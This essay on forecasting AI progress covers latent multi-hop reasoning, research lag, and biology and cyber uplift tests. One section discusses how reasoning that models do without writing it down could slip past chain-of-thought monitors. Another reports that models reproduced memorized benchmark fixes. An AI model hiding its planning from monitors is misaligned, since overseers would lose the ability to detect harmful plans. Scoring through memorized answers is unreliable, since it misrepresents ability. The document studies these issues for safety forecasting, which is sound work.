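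A small, steady error rate would also produce something like this sudden collapse. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, it has a 53% chance of solving a six-disk puzzle and an 8% chance of solving an eight-disk one. At 99.9% per move, its chance at eight disks is 77%. Reducing the error rate tenfold adds about three disks, so the point of collapse can move a long way without any new kind of reasoning. Steady error rates can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier on 12 disks than on ten.

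Lawsen's trials also covered newer models than Apple's, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, which did equally well at writing the program. Progress since then is hard to reconcile with a lasting barrier. On METR's software tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and OpenAI's Astra reached about a working week a year and a half later. These tasks allow tools and are not Hanoi puzzles, but they too require many correct steps in a row. A forecaster who took the collapse as a general ceiling in June 2025 would have badly underestimated progress over the next 18 months.

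### Combining two facts without writing anything

Tests of silent reasoning come closer to measuring the limit that layers impose. A two-hop question requires the answer to one question before the next can be asked, as in "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" A model that can reason in writing writes "John Lennon" and then "Yoko Ono", but one that must answer immediately has to complete both steps within its layers, unless it has memorized the whole answer. Success on real facts is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have memorized them.

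In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided memorization by making up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models on these chains, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The models recalled those facts almost perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise they did no better than chance. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help.

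This failure, which looked fundamental, depended on how the models had learned the facts. Llama could combine two invented facts without writing out its reasoning when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when the first fact was invented, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and the second was real, such as who created that language. It recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, but it correctly answered only about 20% of the questions that required both. That is roughly a third of the score it would have reached if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

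In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested newer models on real facts. He chained unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. In one two-hop question, the model had to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He aimed for a model that always guessed the most common answer to score below 5%.

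| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The best two-hop score in the table rose by 50 percentage points in the 32 months between the releases of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Progress wasn't steady, since Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. The Gemini figures are also less certain than the others, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to prompt it to answer directly, and he marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

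Some of the improvement came from filler, which is text with no content. Greenblatt had the models read the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering, which raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. In December 2025, he had found a smaller gain on easy competition mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports that earlier models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) gained nothing from it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to use filler on two algorithmic tasks, but found the training difficult.

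Filler is consistent with the theorem about layers because it lets a model do more work in parallel without adding sequential steps. The gains are possible because these questions need well under the number of sequential steps that 100 or so layers allow, and the models had been using those layers poorly.

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts silently, and proposed two questions to test this by 2026. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, while both Opus models failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that the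 prediction was wrong. But Gemini 3 Pro got only 36% on a larger set of questions like the harder one, so someone who tested only Gao's question would have overestimated the model.

Studies from later in 2026 help explain why small experiments so often find that models fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of transformers on questions about people's birth years, after general training on a large public collection of text. Every model could recall a single fact at least 99% of the time. On two-hop questions, only the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, while most of the others did little better than guessing. Putting 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of the advantage, even for the largest models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models generalize reliably when the second fact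 resembles their training data and fail when it doesn't. This fits Llama's partial success with real second facts.

### Why silent reasoning matters for oversight

If a model can carry out a long plan only by writing it down, then people, or another AI system, can read the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers could easily lose this opportunity through later design choices. It recommends that developers publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is and, other things being equal, avoid training the reasoning to look nice.

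The limit on silent reasoning therefore offers some protection, and its decline should change forecasts of undetected harm more than forecasts of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful attempts when the model has to write out its plan, and none when it doesn't. If models can plan silently in 5% of cases, 14.5% of attempts go undetected. If they can plan silently in 30% of cases, 37% go undetected. The models might complete the same tasks as before, so a benchmark that allows written reasoning would show no change. A forecaster should still bring forward the date at which a model could do serious harm unnoticed.

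Trivia questions are only a rough guide to how large that change should be. Balesni and colleagues note that a model reasoning about how its developers test it may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, which makes it easier to combine them without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt's results support this. When he gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the problem, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. But these questions only require matching text, which is far simpler than planning. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly, by having a model attempt whole tasks while another model reads its reasoning.

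Researchers have also begun to measure this limit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written step. They calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a specific standard for what counts as interpretable. By their measure, depth in openly available models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

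Silent depth has therefore changed little while silent performance has improved a great deal, which suggests that newer models make better use of the depth they have. That source of improvement will eventually run out if the depth stays the same, but a different architecture could raise the limit all at once. For example, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes to remedy two-hop failures with a looped model, which sends its internal results through the same layers repeatedly. Ordinary further training doesn't change Sheffield and colleagues' measure, so a release that only adds training needn't change a forecast of the limit. The announcement of a new architecture might change it, even if the model's benchmark scores were unremarkable.

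A low limit doesn't guarantee that oversight will work, either. The theorems of He and colleagues show that the serial work happens in the chain of thought, but not that the chain is honest or that a person could understand it.

### The case for lasting limits

Skeptics have better evidence for a lasting limit on silent reasoning than on reasoning in general. The layer bound is a theorem, so more data and better training cannot remove it, and the number of layers is growing slowly. Current models also seem to get much worse at silent reasoning with each added step. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions. Another drop of the same proportion would have left it at about 19% on four hops, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. There is a strong case that ordinary transformers will remain unable to plan silently over dozens of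 dependent steps.

It is harder to argue from the same theorem that AI will stay harmless, because models can write out intermediate steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the proofs, notes that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any computer program. A skeptic can reply that a model may not learn a solution even if it can represent one. The models in Apple's study failed even when given the algorithm, two-hop reasoning fails when the second fact is unfamiliar, and models still have weak judgment on open-ended work. These failures may all occur because models handle familiar patterns much better than new combinations. But the findings are measurements rather than proofs, and scale or tools have already weakened several similar ones.

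### How much a limit should delay a forecast

How much a newly reported limit should delay a forecast depends on whether the dangerous task needs the missing ability and how long the limit will last. The invented timeline in the first section had a median at the end of 2028. Suppose a new limit would delay the milestone by two years if the task needs the missing ability, and otherwise not at all.

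| Chance that the task needs the ability | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | May 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 30% | July 2027 | November 2029 |
| 80% | End of 2028 | October 2030 |

If there is a 30% chance that the limit matters, the median moves by almost a year but the 10th percentile by only two months, because there is still a 70% chance that the limit is irrelevant. A company that has to prepare safeguards for the early cases therefore gains very little time. To gain much more, it must be fairly sure that the task needs the ability, which is difficult to establish for most dangers. For example, Apple's puzzles required models to list every move, but someone breaking into a network can let a program do the repetitive part.

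The two-year delay is also a judgment. Two-hop scores rose from about 10% to 60% in under three years, and filler went from giving no benefit to giving a large one in about the same time. Two years is therefore a plausible allowance for a limit that someone has measured but not proved. These cases may be unusually fast, since people are more likely to notice limits that fall than limits that remain. For a proved limit, the forecaster should instead estimate when developers will adopt a design to which the proof doesn't apply, and whether models can do the task in writing anyway.

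## How long does a single study stay informative?

A measured limit applies to the models tested, which are usually old by the time a reader hears about it. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year. An accurate finding that AI can handle tasks of up to one hour would then be too low by a factor of about seven a year after the test.

### From test to reader

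Researchers choose a model, run the study, write it up and get it through peer review, and readers may then cite the paper for years. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measured much of this delay in 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026, many of them medical, that evaluated language models. The newest model in each publication had been out for a median of 474 days. The table breaks this down by stage and shows how much the best time horizon would have grown in the meantime if it doubled every 131 days.

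| Stage | Median age of the newest model tested | Growth in the best time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Authors post a preprint | 218 days | 3-fold |
| Journal receives a manuscript | 299 days | 5-fold |
| Journal article appears | 505 days | 14-fold |
| Reader uses the article a year later | 870 days | 100-fold |

Peer review causes only part of the delay. Journals took a median of 137 days to publish a manuscript after receiving it. For 81% of the articles published after their model had a successor, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

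Randomized trials, usually the most trusted kind of evidence, lag especially far behind model releases. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median medical trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Trials take longer, but the choice of model seems to contribute more to the lag. About 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies, though there were only 22 such trials.

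A recent publication date therefore doesn't guarantee recent evidence. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies, including three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026. The newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

The growth factors in the table also assume that researchers tested one of the best models of its time, and often they didn't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best public model available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.5 ECI points behind, about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Among the 746 papers that stated their testing dates, the gap was only 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for most of the other papers, so the 10.5-point figure is less certain.

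### METR's trial of experienced developers

Even a quick and careful trial can go out of date within months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a METR study, tested whether AI made skilled programmers faster. The researchers recruited 16 developers of open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

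Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether AI was allowed for each task, so developers couldn't save the easy tasks for AI. When it was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour.

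The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for their result and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it when it didn't help. They already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about those projects. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for small new projects or for later models.

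The first trial appeared in July 2025, about five months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is fast for a randomized trial. In August, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

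Both intervals include zero, but METR was more worried that the data left out the people and tasks AI helped most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

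Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The true saving is 31%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial finds a saving of 10%. The bias in the actual study was probably smaller, since only a minority of developers and tasks were affected.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data gave only very weak evidence of how much larger. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR was more confident and described the acceleration from newer models as "material", though the direction of the change is better supported than its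 size.

METR has considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part if they might have to work entirely without AI. Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

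### The Remote Labor Index

A benchmark is easier to repeat than a trial, so it can show how quickly a finding goes out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional did. Three human evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

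In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI was far from able to do the varied work of the remote labor market.

The news site The Decoder reported later scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and, eight months after the first results, 16.1% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects. The original conclusion was right about the agents of October 2025, but anyone who repeated it 13 months later as a fact about AI would have understated the success rate by a factor of more than 16.

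Scores close to zero can hide progress, as can scores close to the maximum. In the original study, evaluators also compared agents' work in pairs, which let them judge which of two failed attempts was closer to acceptable. Newer models generally ranked higher in these comparisons, which hinted at later progress, even though all of the models failed almost every project.

Some of the later gain may have come from better elicitation. In the original study, GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. The difference is about two projects, so chance could explain it.

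### When the test itself wears out

SWE-bench Verified lasted about a year and a half as a leading measure of coding ability. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 with 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model has to write a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. The benchmark was very informative at first, when scores rose from 33% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5, according to Iacono. Over the next six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

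Much of this apparent slowdown in AI may have come from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if their tests rejected every honest solution, no model could honestly score above about 84%.

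OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes. Because flawed tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, a small change near the top is hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

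### What ages quickly and what lasts

Results about levels of ability, such as rankings, success rates and claims that models cannot do something, go out of date fastest. Iacono's classification puts these in the most sensitive group. Findings about how models fail are more mixed, because a type of error can persist even as it becomes rarer. Effects on people, such as trust or learning, often change more slowly, though they still depend on the model. Iacono presents the classification as a proposal and has not tested it.

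By this standard, the 19% slowdown was the part of METR's trial most likely to go out of date. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may stay informative longer, since it is partly about people. A good method also remains useful after its first results are out of date, but METR's experience shows that it can stop working when people's behavior changes. As fewer people agree to work without AI, new human baselines will be harder to collect, which makes the existing ones more valuable. Next year's models can still be compared with the professionals' work in the Remote Labor Index.

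Comparisons that researchers repeat on each model generation stay informative longest. The 2.5% result is weak evidence about today's models, but it is still useful as the first point in a series. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that a finding isn't false just because it came from an old model.

A finding that a model can't do something usually goes out of date faster than a finding that it can. Later models can usually do what earlier ones could, but a newer model or better elicitation may also turn an earlier failure into a success. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The best agent of October 2025 failed about 234 projects. Fable 5.2 completed about 99, including at least 93 that the earlier agent had failed. So about 40% of the earlier failures became successes within 13 months.

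If failures kept disappearing at that rate, a two-year-old finding that AI cannot do a particular project would have only a 39% chance of still being true. The rate will vary widely between tasks, and a mathematical proof about a network design, like the layer limit in the previous section, doesn't become less reliable with age. But age generally weakens a finding that AI cannot do something much more than a finding that it can.

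An earlier success can't always be repeated. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Developers also restrict abilities on purpose. Anthropic passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, so a public user may not be able to reproduce an earlier result. Neither case matters much for a forecast of what AI can do, because developers still know how to build a model with the ability. A bigger problem is a success that never demonstrated the ability, for instance because the model had memorized the answer.

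### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials of whether AI helps people do harm can take months, while new models come out weeks apart. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using trials on older models to predict the results for new ones. They measure uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. A value of 2 means that people did twice as well with AI. They would then fit a regression:

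U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Researchers would estimate the βs from models tested in both trials and benchmarks, then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift. Different dangers would need different benchmarks, such as biology exams for biological weapons and coding tests for cyberattacks. Developers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a preset threshold.

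There is very little data for fitting a regression of uplift on benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, only five of which reported uplift ratios, for a total of nine ratios. The results are also noisy. In two Anthropic trials, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in the first trial and 1.5 in the second, where the newer Opus 4 scored 2.5. With several benchmarks as predictors and only nine ratios from different tasks, the regression could fit the chance variation almost perfectly and still predict badly.

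The regression could also miss a dangerous new model because benchmark scores stop at 100%. In an invented example, older models scored 40% and 60% on a biology exam and had uplifts of 1.3 and 1.9. A straight line through those points rises by 0.03 per percentage point, so even a perfect score predicts an uplift of only 3.1. The regression could therefore never predict an uplift of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns.

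The ratio is undefined when people without AI cannot do the task at all, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a special warning that AI has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. It is arguably the most important case, but an ordinary regression cannot include it.

The link between benchmark scores and real use may be weaker than the regression assumes. METR's first trial found that programmers worked more slowly with models that did well on coding benchmarks. The link could also change when AI developers add new tools or train models differently. The regression is therefore better for choosing which models need a new trial than for ruling out danger without one.

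### What to ask of any study

Anyone using a study in a forecast should first find out exactly which model the researchers tested. A name like "ChatGPT" covers many versions, and only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified theirs precisely. Abstracts may also be misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

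The next thing to check is the elicitation, including tools, reasoning settings and the number of attempts. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. These choices can change a result considerably. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher. A failure reported without these details is weak evidence about what the model could have done.

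The date of the test also matters, but only 18% of the full papers stated it. If the date is missing, the reader can usually narrow it down, because the researchers must have run the test after the newest model they tested came out and before they published. When discounting a claim about ability for its age, it is safer to count from that model's release date.

Lastly, a reader can check whether anyone has repeated the study on a newer model. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly included such a repeat. If nobody has repeated the study, the reader can often give the failed task to a current model, and one genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that AI cannot do it.

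## What do biological and cyber tests add to the general trend?

Forecasters cannot use a general trend in AI ability to predict when a particular danger will arrive, because each danger requires its own mix of knowledge, practical skill and independent action. Some obstacles also lie outside the model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as good advice. A model can do far more of a network attack alone, because the attack happens on computers, but defenders can repair weaknesses and watch for intruders.

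A danger becomes possible only once all its ingredients are available. Suppose there are three, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of being available by the end of 2028. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them will be available by then is 12.5%. If the same general progress makes them available together, the chance is 50%. A forecaster who uses a general trend to predict when a danger will arrive assumes that its ingredients will arrive together. Tests aimed at one danger can show which ingredients models already supply.

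### The virology test that models passed early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and when it would reach them.

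The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, although the test's questions already existed. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

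Their risk estimates were consistent with their dates. The 1.5% figure was conditional on a model matching the top team in early 2026. Under Carlsmith's 1/k limit, someone whose estimate is 0.3% today and would rise fivefold to 1.5% after such a result can give that result at most a 20% chance. Once o3 had matched the team, that person should have raised their estimate most of the way to 1.5%.

A later survey did not show that increase. Months after o3's result, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a very similar risk in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The respondents were different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent. But the earlier group may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also guide a beginner through the work. Without clear evidence of that,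 the actual score looked less alarming.

These forecasts depended heavily on obstacles outside the model. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those measures removed about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI without making the models less capable. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how it converts test results into estimates of risk, also drawing on past cases and expert judgment.

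### Novices in a real laboratory

A model that can suggest what an expert would may not be able to help a beginner do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners in this way. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

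For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

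The trial is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 64% chance of missing the effect. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the odds, and someone who started at 50% for each possibility should move only to 60% for no effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have had a 27% chance of missing the effect, so someone who started at 50% for no effect and 50% for a tripling should move to 78% for no effect.

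Computer-based tests of novices gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The table shows results from both studies.

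| What novices did | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the virology troubleshooting test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Answered questions across all the computer-based tests | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Grew cells successfully in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The advantage AI gave people on computer-based tasks disappeared in one test of long-form virology questions, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers suspected this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper. AI may therefore help most when the main difficulty is finding the right information.

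Hong and colleagues suggest that experts' questions make models look more useful to beginners than they are. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial provides little evidence about people with more training. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The trial also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

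### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

Better models may not help novices much if they failed for lack of practice, but the general trend is a good reason to expect change if they failed because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND.

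They concentrated on one core task's planning step, which participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task. That 21% success rate made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested a range of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

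Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect even if beginners are no better at laboratory work.

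*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few people in either group finished the whole core sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

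Models are also taking over some of the work that users would otherwise do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory check, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions that an OpenAI model wrote. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now do some biological design work on their own, and that experts can use them to test many more designs. A trial in which novices do everything by hand can't detect these changes.

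Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the trial, whereas they had underestimated its score on the virology test. Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed the 77 people mentioned earlier for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, while virologists, who knew the work best, expected 30% and 40%. Adjusting the forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI progress would have improved those for the test score but worsened those for the trial.

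After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a reasonable update from a small trial of models that were already being replaced. Their predictions for future trials are harder to defend, especially since the reanalysis. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, which implies that better AI advice would make little difference.

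### Cyber tests across model generations

A model can attempt a cyberattack itself, so testing its hacking ability requires no laboratory or human novices. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested successive models since 2023. It uses short exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps.

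For the short exercises, AISI computes a time horizon much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimated doubling time of eight months as of November 2025, and 4.7 months as of February 2026, counting from the appearance of reasoning models in late 2024. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period, so the general trend was a good guide to the pace in cyber up to that point.

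Then two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both cyber trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings, so a rough extrapolation puts an eight-hour horizon around the start of 2029 at the November rate and in late summer 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

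Six tasks are too few to measure a horizon precisely, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model for hacking at the time. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump. The exercises could not have settled this, because the tasks take at most 12 hours and the models succeeded at almost all of them. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

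The ranges gave clearer evidence of what the new models could do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The completion rate rose from zero to 30% in one release, but the average share of steps completed rose from half to about two-thirds, so a forecaster who tracked steps would have had some warning.

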